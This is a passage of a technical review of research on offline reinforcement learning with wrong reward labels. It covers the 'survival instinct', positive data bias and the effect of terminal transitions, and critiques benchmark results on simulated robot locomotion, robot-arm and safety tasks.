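where μ(τ) is the trajectory's share of the original data, R(τ) its reward and π(τ) its probability under the new policy. If every kept trajectory has a reward of 1, this is ordinary imitation of the filtered data. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, likewise treat behaviour cloning on curated data as a form of reinforcement learning.

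### Terminal transitions

Whether the algorithm treats a failed run as short depends on how the dataset stores the run's last step. A terminal transition has no future value, which is mathematically the same as moving to a state where the agent stays forever and receives zero reward. If a fall is stored as terminal, the data therefore covers the state that follows it, and the agent can fall over without leaving the data.

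The effect appears in a simplified hopper that earns a true reward of 1 for each step it stays on its feet. The table compares never falling with falling after ten steps, for γ = 0.99. For data without falls, the values are calculated by assuming that the algorithm assigns −200 to whatever follows a fall, the lowest value that Li and colleagues allowed in ATAC and PSPI for such labels.

| Labels | Never falling | Falling, with the fall stored as terminal | Falling, with the fall deleted |
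|---|---|---|---|
| true reward | 100 | 10 | −171 |
| zero | 0 | 0 | −181 |
| random, 0 to 1 | 50 | 5 | −176 |
| negated | −100 | −10 | −190 |

If the data include the fall, the agent has no reason to stay up when the reward labels are all zero, and a strong reason to fall when they are negated. Deleting the fall from the data makes staying up the better choice under all four sets of labels.

Li and colleagues therefore deleted the falls from the hopper and walker2d datasets before training with wrong rewards. Removing only the terminal flag would not have worked, because D4RL stores a placeholder rather than a real next state after a terminal step. In Meta-World, they instead added a terminal flag whenever the robot reached its goal. In both cases, the people who prepared the data decided which endings an agent could treat as permanent.

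Deleting the falls can itself lower an algorithm's score. Li and colleagues also trained each algorithm except the decision transformer on the true reward with the falls removed. On the hopper medium-replay data, ATAC's normalized score barely moved, from 101.5 to 99.4, and PSPI's went from 101.4 to 99.1. IQL fell from 61.0 to 6.1 and CQL from 79.7 to 4.4. They suspect that training becomes less stable without terminal transitions. These drops complicate any comparison for IQL and CQL. On walker2d medium-expert, for example, CQL scored 109.3 with the original data and 0.8 with zero labels, but it also scored −0.2 with correct labels and no falls, so the low score with zero labels doesn't show that it needs the reward.

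Researchers in imitation learning had already found that the way episodes end carries information about the task. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied methods that train a classifier to tell an expert's steps from the agent's, then reward the agent for steps classified as the expert's. A common formula for this reward is always positive, while the end of an episode implicitly earns 0, so the agent gains by keeping the episode going. To measure the effect, they replaced the classifier with an untrained one that gave every step the same score. The agent practised in the simulator with this constant reward and no demonstrations, yet it scored about 1,000 points on the hopper task, roughly a third of the expert's total and more than behaviour cloning.

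The hopper's true reward includes one point for each step it stays on its feet, and a full episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the agent's total is about what a hopper would earn by standing still. Ending the episode after a fall can teach a robot to stay up, but the result provides no evidence that it can teach the robot to move forward.

The same bias can hurt performance on a different task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two in which the agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in preference for ending early does well when steps earn −1 and badly when they earn +1, so testing it on only one of the tasks would be misleading.

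Kostrikov and colleagues addressed this bias by learning a reward for the end of an episode instead of assuming it was 0. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this does not handle tasks with several endings, only some of which are successes. Offline datasets have the same problem if they use one flag for both falling over and reaching the goal.

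### Good bias and good demonstrators

The grid shows that a dataset can have positive bias without expert behaviour, and the reverse is also possible. For example, an operator might roll forward 99% of the time in each corridor square and slip through a door the other 1%. This operator would reach the charger in 97% of runs, for an average return of about 0.79. A clone that takes the most frequent action in each square would get 0.81.

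However, the dataset now covers the doors. If it stores the exits as terminal transitions, an agent trained on negated labels values a door at 0 and the charger at −0.81, so it leaves. Li and colleagues describe this kind of case, in which the data come from an expert who rarely takes very bad actions. Imitation works well on such data, but they have no positive bias, because a rare action counts as much as a common one under the definition.

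### The main theorem

The main theorem combines positive data bias with the survival instinct. It keeps the assumptions of the previous section and adds that the data are 1/ε-positively biased with respect to R̃. As before, κ(δ) is the most data reward that a policy can gain by accepting an out-of-coverage cost of up to δ, and K is an upper bound on it. If the algorithm is (K/δ + 2)-admissible, then for every data reward in R̃ the learned policy π̂ satisfies, with high probability,

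V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι), with ι = δ + κ(δ) + e,

where e is an error that vanishes as the dataset grows. The same ι limits the discounted probability that the agent leaves the coverage.

In the proof, pessimism ensures that π̂ solves the constrained problem to within ι, and the definition of positive bias converts this into a bound on the true return. More data and more pessimism reduce ι but leave ε unchanged. In the earlier example with ε = 5, even unlimited similar recordings would guarantee a return of only 95 out of 100. Li and colleagues omit ε from the informal version of the theorem, which is accurate only if the bias is infinite.

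The definition of positive bias is almost exactly what the last step of the proof needs, so the theorem is only as useful as that assumption is realistic. The theorem describes what happens if a dataset is positively biased, but it doesn't show that any real dataset is. Showing that would take experiments or an argument about how people collected the data.

### Is offline RL "doubly robust"?

Li and colleagues conclude that offline RL is "doubly robust", meaning that it can learn a near-optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias. The term comes from methods that estimate a policy's value from recorded data by combining a model of rewards with a model of the behaviour policy. These estimates remain accurate if either model is right.

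Both halves of the claim assume that the data cover an optimal policy. If every corridor recording stops at square 2, neither correct labels nor positive bias can lead a pessimistic agent to the charger. The definition of positive bias includes this requirement. It compares policies inside the data with the best policy anywhere, so a small ε implies that some nearly optimal policy stays inside the data.

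The two protections are also not fully separate, despite the name. A correct reward is the special case in which the class R̃ contains only the true reward, and ε is then 0 for any dataset that covers an optimal policy. In general, the outcome depends on whether the labels and the coverage together allow the agent to prefer a bad policy. Any labels will do if the data contain only good behaviour, but the labels have to rank policies correctly if the data contain every kind of behaviour. Most datasets are somewhere in between, and a partly wrong reward may be harmless on one and ruinous on another.

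### Where the task specification went

These conditions suggest a less mysterious explanation for success with wrong rewards. People have specified the task through their decisions about who acts, when recording stops and which runs to keep, rather than through the reward. The title of Li and colleagues' workshop version calls this source "Implicit Human Bias in Data".

In the hopper datasets, the stopping rule carries information about staying upright but, as the experiment with a constant reward suggests, probably not about moving forward. Information about moving forward can come from the recorded policy. The policy behind the medium dataset had learned from the true reward for a while, so an agent that learns from its recordings with zero labels still benefits from that training. The policy behind the random datasets had never learned from a reward, so an agent trained on them has to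 rely more on the stopping rule.

A medical example also suggests that the choice of demonstrator matters. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) trains a blood glucose controller on recordings labelled according to patients' preferences. The researchers negated labels to imitate extreme labelling errors, and performance deteriorated significantly only when every label was wrong. They suggest that pessimism kept the controller close to the demonstrator's behaviour, and that the demonstrator probably shared some of the patients' aims, such as keeping glucose within a healthy range. Averaging could explain the robustness only while fewer than half the labels were wrong. The demonstrator's behaviour replaced the labels only in part, since performance did suffer when all of them were reversed.

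The survival instinct is still not trivial on this account, because an agent may have to look ahead to use the information in the data, as the failure of cloning on the grid showed.

Putting the specification in the data can also be worthwhile, because some decisions about data are easier to get right than a reward. The hopper's true reward is its forward speed plus the bonus for staying up, minus 0.001 times the squared torque, and its designer had to choose how much each part should count. The stopping rule needs only three thresholds, and a person with a stop button only has to recognise trouble. Li and colleagues also stress that an agent may be able to learn from good behaviour alone. Nobody would then have to harm patients to show a medical program what to avoid.

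The decisions must be consistent, however. Suppose someone adds one more lava episode to the grid data but forgets to end it at the lava, so the agent continues across ordinary squares for the last 14 steps. With negated labels and β = 0.1, those 14 steps add 0.14 in reward but incur 1.4 in penalties, because each appears in only one episode. The six steps up to and including the lava are worth 1.05, less about 0.03 in penalties, which brings the route's total to about −0.24. The route to the key is worth at most −0.92, so the agent now walks into the lava.

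When the agent has to learn the task from the data alone, one step into the lava that fails to end the episode, out of 401, is enough to change the outcome. With the true reward, reversing the reward label on one of those steps would change their average by only 0.005, and the agent would still go to the key.

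## Locomotion tasks trained with wrong rewards

The main experiment on whether ordinary datasets have a positive bias uses D4RL's simulated robots. Li and colleagues used all five types of recording for the hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah, 15 datasets in total. They trained ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and the decision transformer on each dataset with each of four rewards: the true reward, zero, a random number between 0 and 1 for every step, and the negated true reward. They repeated each final run with ten random seeds and tested each agent for 50 episodes in the simulator, so each score below is an average over 500 episodes, measured with the true reward.

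The walker2d's reward resembles the hopper's, with a bonus for staying up. The halfcheetah's reward is its forward speed minus 0.1 times the squared torque, with no bonus for staying up. Its episodes never end early.

The table gives normalized scores for ATAC on eight of the datasets. Most of the standard errors are below four points.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
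|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| hopper expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| walker2d medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
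| halfcheetah medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the hopper expert data, the choice of labels makes no visible difference, as the theory predicts for recordings of near-optimal behaviour. On the hopper medium data, ATAC with wrong labels beats the clone by about 40 points and also beats ATAC with the true reward. On the halfcheetah medium-expert data, wrong labels halve ATAC's score, leaving it well below the clone.

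### Why the hopper outdoes its recordings

A hopper's score combines how long it stays up with how fast it moves. Li and colleagues also report episode lengths, which allow the two to be separated. D4RL's reference returns for the hopper are about −20 for a random policy and 3,234 for an expert, so any normalized score can be converted back into a return. Dividing that return by the average episode length gives the average reward per step. The bonus for staying up accounts for 1 point of that reward, and forward speed accounts for almost all the rest.

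The table shows the number of steps before the episode ends (at most 1,000) and the reward per step for ATAC. One column comes from a control run that used the true reward and data with the falls deleted.

| Hopper data | Recorded behaviour | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 22 / 0.8 | 79 / 2.0 | 567 / 1.0 | 714 / 1.0 | 553 / 1.0 | 959 / 1.0 |
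| medium | 457 / 3.1 | 808 / 3.4 | 840 / 3.4 | 1,000 / 3.0 | 999 / 3.0 | 998 / 3.0 |
| medium-replay | 197 / 2.4 | 1,000 / 3.3 | 1,000 / 3.2 | 905 / 2.3 | 909 / 2.7 | 910 / 1.7 |

On the medium data, agents trained with wrong reward labels hop at about the recorded speed but hardly ever fall. Their scores double because their episodes are twice as long. Li and colleagues observe that a run's score in these recordings is almost proportional to its length. The agent trained on the true reward hops faster but falls after about 800 steps, so it scores lower.

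On the medium data, the hopper barely slows down when trained with negated rewards, even though they penalize forward speed. A single policy produced that data, which probably contains no slower way to stay up for long.

The random data show what the survival instinct achieves when the recorded policy has no skill to imitate. ATAC scores 30.5 with negated labels and 5.6 with the true reward, but the agent trained on negated labels has only learned to stand. It earns 1.0 points per step, almost all of it from the bonus for staying up. This is consistent with the previous section's suggestion that the stopping rule could teach a hopper to stay upright but not to move forward. With the true reward and the falls left in, the agent earns twice as much per step, but it lurches forward and falls over after 79 steps.

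Walker2d follows the same pattern on its medium data. ATAC with zero labels stays upright for the full 1,000 steps, compared with 840 for the recorded policy, and this accounts for most of the rise in score from 62.0 to 76.6. On the random data, no algorithm scores above 7.2 with any labels. ATAC with zero labels lasts 231 steps there before falling, eleven times as long as the recorded policy.

### Several ways to stay inside the data

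Because the medium-replay data record a whole learning process, an agent can behave in more than one way and still stay within the data. Li and colleagues attribute the larger effect of wrong labels on these datasets to this diversity. The clearest case is PSPI on the hopper. Trained with negated labels, it stays up for all 1,000 steps and scores 31.0, with almost no variation between seeds. Standing still for a whole episode gives a normalized score of 31, so PSPI has apparently learned to stand still while staying within the data. Under negated labels, standing still earns more reward than hopping. With the true reward, PSPI scores about 100, whether or not its data include falls.

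The agent survived perfectly but failed at the task, as expected in the constrained problem when several policies stay inside the data and the reward labels rank them badly.

Training with wrong rewards on diverse data can still work far better than behavior cloning. On the walker2d medium-replay data, ATAC trained with zero rewards scores 67.2, while behavior cloning scores 19.3. Avoiding the recorded falls raises the score a lot, even when the rewards give the agent no guidance about speed.

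The medium-expert data combine recordings from a weaker policy and an expert one, which makes it easier to see which behaviour an algorithm chooses. For the halfcheetah, the weaker half averages 40.7 and the expert half 88.1. With negated labels, ATAC scores 41.0, PSPI 42.2, IQL 37.9 and CQL 42.4. All four scores are close to the weaker policy's average, so the negated reward appears to have steered the algorithms to the slower of the two recorded gaits. On walker2d, ATAC with negated labels scores 72.7 on both the medium and medium-expert data, staying up for practically every step in both cases. By contrast, adding the expert recordings raised its score from 86.8 to 105.9 when it was trained with the true reward.

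### The halfcheetah, where every episode has the same length

All halfcheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so the length of a run doesn't indicate its quality. Averaged over the five datasets, the four algorithms that estimate values score between 56 and 61 with the true reward and between 44 and 51 when all rewards are set to zero, while behaviour cloning scores 48. Without a useful reward, staying within these data is roughly the same as imitating them.

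On the halfcheetah random data, ATAC scores 2.2 with the true reward and with each of the wrong ones. This is because ATAC fails to use the true reward, not because the data already specify running. On the same data, CQL reaches 30.7 with the true reward and at most 1.0 without it, and IQL drops from 18.6 to about 2. A score that stays the same when the labels change is therefore not enough to show robustness, since it can mean either that the reward was unnecessary or that the algorithm could not exploit it.

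Not every score fits these explanations. On the halfcheetah medium-replay data, ATAC scores higher with negated labels (40.3) than with zeros (33.7), even though the negated labels favour slower running. Li and colleagues do not explain this.

### Deleted falls

On hopper and walker2d, the runs with wrong rewards used data with the falls removed, while the standard runs with the true reward used data that included them. The control run uses the true reward with the falls removed, to show how much of each difference comes from removing them. The table averages results over the ten hopper and walker2d datasets.

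| Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 80 | 81 | 75 | 74 | 67 |
| PSPI | 82 | 82 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| IQL | 71 | 33 | 49 | 45 | 45 |
| CQL | 73 | 21 | 22 | 22 | 40 |
| Decision transformer | 71 | not run | 68 | 69 | 70 |

Deleting the falls has almost no effect on ATAC and PSPI on average. The 5 to 15 points they lose with wrong labels are therefore a fair estimate of how much the true reward added to their scores. Behaviour cloning averages 55 on the same datasets, and both algorithms score clearly higher than that with any of the labels.

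CQL loses 52 points from deleting the falls alone, and it loses no more when zeros also replace the true reward. On the walker2d medium data, deleting the falls while keeping the correct reward lowers its score from 81.4 to 2.1, and with zeros it scores 2.0. The reward labels didn't cause that drop, but the similar scores don't show that CQL can do without a reward. The agent already can't walk with the correct reward, so the comparison can't test whether the reward matters.

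Once the falls are deleted, IQL often does better with wrong rewards than with correct ones. On walker2d medium-expert, it scores 28.0 with the true reward and 106.2 with all rewards set to zero. We therefore can't use the hopper and walker2d results for IQL and CQL to judge how much these algorithms need the reward, but we can use their halfcheetah results, since halfcheetah had no falls to delete.

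Deleting the falls also explains why wrong rewards beat the true reward on the hopper random data. Without the falls, ATAC's score with the true reward rises from 5.6 to 18.8, which is as good as its score with random labels and within the error of its score with zeros. Only the negated labels still seem to help, perhaps because they reward standing still more than lunging. On the hopper medium data, deleting the falls raises the true-reward score from 84.8 to 88.1, still about six points below the score with zeros.

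Li and colleagues do not report a control in which an agent learns from wrong rewards with the falls left in the data. By the calculation in the previous section, zero rewards would then give the agent no incentive to keep the hopper upright. The hopper results are evidence about recordings with the failures removed.

### How the algorithms differ

ATAC and PSPI, the two provably pessimistic algorithms, keep the hopper and walker2d upright much longer than the recorded policies with almost any reward labels. Li and colleagues found that IQL and CQL do this less often with wrong labels. One reason might be that ATAC and PSPI, unlike IQL and CQL, start with 100,000 steps of behaviour cloning, so they begin close to the data. That can't be the whole explanation, since on the hopper medium data they finish 35 to 41 points above the clone.

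IQL with zero labels is nearly a behaviour-cloning algorithm, because if every estimated value is zero, it gives all recorded actions equal weight. On 12 of the 15 datasets, it scores within six points of behaviour cloning. Copying therefore explains most of IQL's performance with zero labels, although Li and colleagues take its performance with wrong rewards as a sign that algorithms without explicit pessimism can sometimes be pessimistic enough. The largest exception is the hopper expert data, where IQL scores 66.7 and behaviour cloning scores 110.6. The two would be the same if the estimated values were exact, so estimation errors probably explain the gap.

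CQL used a smaller network than ATAC and PSPI, which might have caused its failures, so Li and colleagues retrained it with the larger one. On walker2d medium it still scored only 5.0 with all-zero rewards, and 0.1 with the true reward and no falls. On hopper medium, its true-reward score fell from 85.0 to 48.0 with the larger network, below the 75.8 it reached with negated labels. Li and colleagues describe the two networks as performing similarly, which is true of the overall pattern, but the 37-point drop on hopper medium is larger than many of the effects in this experiment.

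Changing the reward labels barely affects the decision transformer. Its average score changes by at most three points on hopper and walker2d and by less than one on halfcheetah. Li and colleagues gave it the previous 20 steps and a target drawn from the top tenth of returns in the data, as measured by the data reward. When all rewards are zero, every target is zero and carries no information. With negated labels on the hopper medium data, the shortest runs have the highest returns, because each step subtracts about three points. The model is then in effect conditioned to imitate the hoppers that fell soonest, yet it scores 62.6, compared with 62.4 when conditioned on the best runs. Li and colleagues suggest that the labels may matter little because the model never explicitly maximizes returns. The true reward clearly helps only on the hopper medium-replay data, where the model scores 84.0,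 against 61 to 69 with the wrong rewards.

The theory doesn't easily explain the decision transformer's scores. With every reward labelled zero, the decision transformer does the same job as a behaviour clone, predicting the recorded action, and it has no pessimism. Yet it scores 60.7 on the hopper medium-replay data, compared with 26.7 for the clone, and 53.9 on the walker2d version, compared with 19.3. Its 20 steps of history may let it recognise which of the many recorded policies it is continuing, so that it keeps to a competent one, but nobody seems to have tested this. Until someone does, beating behaviour cloning with wrong labels isn't enough to show that an agent has a survival instinct, because a better imitator might achieve part of ATAC's lead on these datasets.

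### The true reward returns through tuning

Most offline algorithms have settings that control how closely the agent keeps to its data. Li and colleagues tried four settings for each algorithm except the decision transformer, which they did not tune. For each combination of dataset and reward labels, they trained two seeds per setting and kept the setting with the highest normalized score, which is the true reward measured in the simulator. So even when they trained the tuned algorithms on zero rewards, they used the true reward to choose the settings.

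They then trained ten new seeds with the chosen setting, which guards against reporting a lucky run. But the choice still depended on information beyond the fixed dataset and the wrong reward, so someone with only those two could not have made it.

The selected settings show the effect of the leak, since tuning tended to make the agent less responsive to the labels when they were misleading. In ATAC and PSPI, β sets how much weight the critic gives to fitting the recorded rewards and transitions relative to pessimism. A low β makes the agent more pessimistic and less responsive to the labels, which is the reverse of β in PEVI. The options were 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. With negated labels, the chosen β was 1 or lower in 28 of the 30 combinations of algorithm and dataset, compared with 15 with the true reward. For ATAC on the hopper medium-replay data, tuning selected 100 with the true reward and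 0.1 with the negated one.

How much this helped is unknown, because the published tables contain results only for the chosen settings. Two seeds are also few for choosing settings. PSPI averaged 101.1 on the hopper medium-expert data with random labels during tuning, but 58.8 in the final runs.

Tuning leaks little information about the true reward, however. Choosing one of four settings conveys at most two bits, which might be enough to separate a setting that works from one that collapses, but not to describe how to hop. The halfcheetah results support this. The same choice of settings was available on the medium-expert data, yet ATAC's best scores with wrong labels were 41 to 46, far below the clone's, so tuning did not make up for data that do not favour good behaviour.

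The main positive result still holds, in a weaker form, despite both problems. On the hopper and walker2d medium data, ATAC and PSPI trained with wrong labels produce agents better than the recorded policy and its clone at some setting, and deleting the falls does not explain this. The experiment doesn't show that a person without the simulator could find that setting. With zeros as labels on the hopper medium data, the best β for ATAC was 100, whereas someone who distrusts the labels would naturally choose a low β in advance.

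The evidence that rewards matter on diverse data is stronger. Even with generous tuning, ATAC with negated labels scored only 48.1 on the hopper medium-replay data, compared with 99.4 for the true reward with the same falls deleted. The claim that wrong labels can beat the true reward now has little support. Deleting the falls accounted for most of that advantage on the hopper random data, and the six-point advantage on the hopper medium data is small given that a choice based on two seeds can be off by forty points.

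### Later tests

Li and colleagues count 7,500 training runs in the D4RL experiments, excluding those for the decision transformer. Each took about five and a half hours on a cloud machine, so repeating them all would take roughly 41,000 hours. No one seems to have repeated the D4RL experiments in full by late 2026, but other researchers have reused pieces of the method.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied the same three kinds of wrong reward to candidate datasets and rejected those on which the reward made no difference. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that on most of its tasks, IQL's scores with learned rewards fell between its scores with zeroed rewards and with true rewards. This fits the D4RL results, where zeroed rewards lower IQL's scores to about those of behavior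 cloning.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) runs most of its evaluation on another collection of simulated robots, the DeepMind Control Suite, to avoid the survival instinct in D4RL. On two of the suite's walker tasks, running and flipping, it compares the true reward with one learned from preferences. The learned reward gave both good and bad steps values closer to the middle of the range, and agents that used it scored substantially lower. Episodes in these tasks have a fixed length, so the result resembles the one for halfcheetah. The comparison is loose, however, because the reward was distorted rather than replaced and the method was not one of the five that Li and colleagues tested.

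*From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) builds substitute rewards for D4RL from expert demonstrations. It measures how familiar a step is by how well one network predicts another's outputs. The method performs competitively with methods that use the true reward, but this does not show that an agent can do without a reward, because the substitute rewards contain information about expert behaviour.

Li and colleagues named model-based algorithms and image datasets as the obvious gaps in their experiment, and both still appear to be open. Model-based algorithms matter because the proof covers several of them, including MOPO, but no published test has trained any of them on wrong reward labels. Their learned simulator might predict that the agent recovers from a stumble when the data end at the stumble. A pessimistic algorithm would then have to detect that no data supported the prediction. Images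 raise a similar problem for every algorithm, since a network must determine from pixels alone whether a state is close to anything in the data.

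## Goal-reaching tasks and data filtered for safety

The rule that ended the hopper's recordings was built into the simulator, but in two further experiments Li and colleagues modified the data themselves. They marked the moment of success in recordings of a robot arm and deleted unsafe steps from recordings of robots navigating around hazards.

### Robot-arm tasks with a marked success

In the Meta-World tasks, a simulated arm must press a button, open a drawer, insert a peg and so on. Li and colleagues used 15 of these tasks. For each one, they recorded 110 runs of a hand-written controller supplied with the benchmark, 10 unaltered and 100 with random noise added. They then used true, zero, random and negated rewards to train the same five algorithms as on D4RL, with ten seeds per setting. Each final agent attempted 50 goals that were not in its data, and its score is the share it reached.

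They also changed the environment, whose original data they say generally have no positive bias. They rescaled the true reward from [0, 10] to [−1, 0] and ended each episode with a terminal flag as soon as the arm reached its goal. An episode that had not succeeded after 500 steps ended with a time-out, which does not count as terminal.

### Why the flag is a label of success

A successful run ends in a terminal step with a future value of 0. When a run times out, the data stop without a terminal step, so a pessimistic algorithm assigns a low value to whatever follows. For these tasks, the discount factor was 0.998, and ATAC and PSPI could assign values as low as −1,000. The table compares a success after 100 steps with a failure after 500, assuming the algorithm assigns −1,000 to whatever follows the time-out.

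| Labels | Success after 100 steps | Failure after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| true reward, −1 to 0 | −91 to 0 | −684 to −368 |
| zero | 0 | −368 |
| random, 0 to 1 | about 45 | about −209 |
| negated, 0 to 1 | 0 to 91 | −368 to −51 |

A successful run is worth more than an unsuccessful one under every set of labels. With zero labels, this is only because of the flag. Without it, a successful run would also continue to step 500 and time out, and both runs would be worth −368, so the agent would have no reason to prefer success.

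With negated labels, the flag has to be combined with strong pessimism. Failing for 500 steps earns up to 316 in discounted reward, more than any run that succeeds in 100 steps. Even if the value at the time-out fell to a floor of −500, the failed run would still be worth up to 132, and the agent would do better to fail. Li and colleagues similarly note that long failures earn more under random and negated labels, so the algorithm has to carry the low value at the time-out back through hundreds of steps.

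The calculation assumes that no other recording continues from the place where a failed run stops. If the arm hovers in one spot for its last hundred steps, the data include hovering there, and an agent could hover indefinitely without leaving the states and actions the data cover.

Something has to decide whether and when the arm succeeded in each recorded run. A sparse reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, contains the same information. An agent trained on "zero reward" in this experiment therefore has a correct signal of the goal, stored in a different column of the dataset. It lacks the step-by-step guidance of Meta-World's hand-crafted reward, and it has no incentive to hurry, because a success is worth 0 whenever it comes. The success rate does not penalise slowness either, as long as the arm finishes in time.

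### Meta-World results

The table gives success rates in per cent for behaviour cloning and ATAC on eight of the tasks. Some standard errors are as large as 13 points.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| peg-insert-side | 58 | 82 | 88 | 92 |
| reach | 59 | 86 | 81 | 81 |
| push | 19 | 48 | 48 | 27 |
| pick-place | 15 | 38 | 35 | 24 |
| hand-insert | 39 | 80 | 36 | 61 |
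| drawer-open | 88 | 72 | 35 | 69 |
| box-close | 57 | 20 | 50 | 53 |
| bin-picking | 72 | 41 | 49 | 37 |

Peg-insert-side is the clearest success. ATAC beats the behavior-cloned policy by at least 24 points whichever reward labels it is trained on, and it does no better with the true reward than with the wrong ones.

On box-close and bin-picking, behavior cloning beats ATAC even when ATAC has the true reward. Li and colleagues suggest that the cause may be overfitting, or optimization errors over such long episodes. ATAC's higher score on box-close with wrong reward labels therefore mainly shows that training on this task is unreliable, and is poor evidence that wrong labels help.

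The hand-insert data seem to contain what an agent needs to learn the task without the correct reward. PSPI scores 81 with either true or negated labels. ATAC falls from 80 with true labels to 36 with zero labels, but it scores 61 with negated labels, which are more misleading, so the drop with zero labels seems to come from ATAC's failure to learn from the data.

Averages over all 15 tasks put these cases in proportion. Behaviour cloning averages 71.

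| Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 73 | 72 | 71 |
| PSPI | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| IQL | 69 | 70 | 56 |
| CQL | 48 | 43 | 42 |
| Decision transformer | 59 | 59 | 60 |

Wrong labels cost ATAC and PSPI almost nothing on average, but the true reward gains them almost nothing over cloning.

The informative tasks are therefore the six on which ATAC trained with the true reward beats the clone by at least 19 points: peg-insert-side, reach, push, pick-place, hand-insert and door-open. With zero labels, ATAC keeps most or all of that gain on every task except hand-insert. With negated labels, it still beats the clone on all six, though by only eight or nine points on push and pick-place.

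The decision transformer does not use terminal flags, so its scores cannot come from the marked successes. It scores 99 or 100 on button-press, door-open, drawer-close and drawer-open with any labels, which suggests that careful copying is enough for those four tasks. It never scores above 7 on peg-insert-side.

Li and colleagues did not train agents on wrong rewards without the success flag, so the experiment cannot show how much of ATAC's gain depends on that flag. As with D4RL, they also chose each algorithm's settings by its true performance. The results support the claim that, on several tasks, a pessimistic algorithm can learn from a record of which runs succeeded instead of a detailed reward, but not that it can learn without any reward.

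### When safe data should give a safe agent

Li and colleagues' main theorem has a corollary about safety. If the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay inside the data, then offline RL learns a policy that visits only safe states with high probability. This follows because the theorem limits the probability that a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves the states covered by a large enough dataset, and here all of those states are safe.

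The corollary does not require positive data bias, because it guarantees nothing about task performance. Suppose the corridor robot's operator sometimes left it parked in square 1 for the whole run. An agent that parks there forever satisfies the corollary but never reaches the charger.

The policy that made the recordings doesn't have to be safe either, and the hopper's was not. Li and colleagues contrast learning from safe data alone with constrained offline RL, in which algorithms learn from safe and unsafe recordings together.

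Filtering data for safety can easily break the condition that a safe policy can stay inside the data. Suppose the floor in square 3 is wet, and someone deletes every transition recorded there. If no recording shows the robot parking, the data stop at the edge of square 3, and every policy eventually leaves them. The corollary then no longer applies, even though the remaining data are safe. When it does apply, it limits only how often the agent leaves the data, not how much damage the agent does afterwards.

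### The Safety Gymnasium test

To test the prediction, Li and colleagues used 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns rewards for its task and incurs costs for unsafe behaviour. Two robots, point and car, each perform four tasks (goal, button, push and circle) at two difficulty levels. The researchers deleted every transition with a non-zero cost and trained ordinary ATAC and PSPI on the rest. For comparison, they used the benchmark's published results for the best specialised algorithm on each task. Those algorithms use the full dataset, and many also receive the cost limit.

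The costs are normalized so that the limit is 1. The benchmark averages each agent's cost relative to three limits, 20, 40 and 80, which is equivalent to a single limit of 34.29 per episode. Each cell below gives the normalized reward and then the cost.

| Task | ATAC | PSPI | Best specialised algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.58 / 0.94 | 0.59 / 0.90 | 0.71 / 0.98 |
| CarPush1 | 0.33 / 0.96 | 0.32 / 0.75 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
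| PointButton1 | 0.08 / 0.82 | 0.10 / 1.04 | 0.13 / 1.35 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.55 / 2.30 | 0.45 / 2.55 | 0.40 / 1.31 |
| CarCircle1 | 0.66 / 5.51 | 0.64 / 5.92 | 0.60 / 1.73 |

ATAC stayed within the limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, PSPI on 6, and the best specialised algorithm on 7. Both ATAC and PSPI exceeded the limit on all four circle tasks, with costs between 2.39 and 5.99. Li and colleagues call the results preliminary and suspect that the circle datasets are simply hard, since the specialised algorithms also did poorly on them.

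These results compare respectably with those of other methods for such a crude filter, but they only weakly support the corollary. The filtered data contain no step with a cost, so an agent that stayed inside them should incur almost none. On PointGoal1, ATAC's cost of 0.94 corresponds to a total of about 32 per episode. Its lowest cost on any task, 0.51 on PointPush1, is still about 17 per episode. These agents regularly left the filtered data and still met the cost limit because it allows this much cost.

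The selection rule explains part of this. For each dataset, Li and colleagues tried four settings and kept the one with the highest reward among those within the cost limit, which favours agents whose cost is just below it. They measured reward and cost in the simulator. The reported numbers come from the same three seeds used to choose the setting, with no fresh runs to guard against luck.

The experiment lacks two controls. All these agents were trained on the true reward, so it does not test the claim that safe data protect an agent whatever its reward labels. ATAC was also not trained on the unfiltered data, so we can't tell how much filtering reduced the cost.

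The deletion depends on cost labels. The benchmark records a cost for every transition, and the filter checks whether each cost is zero. The person preparing the data therefore uses a safety signal, although the learning algorithm never receives one.

### Deleting steps or whole runs

More recent work suggests that the crude filter may be part of the problem. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, filtered whole trajectories and then cloned the ones they kept. They used 15 tasks from the same benchmark, ten of which Li and colleagues had also used. The table compares total costs per episode on those ten, with ATAC's costs converted from the normalized scale.

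| Task | Cloning all the data | ATAC, costly steps deleted | Cloning only runs within the cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 37 | 32 | 13 |
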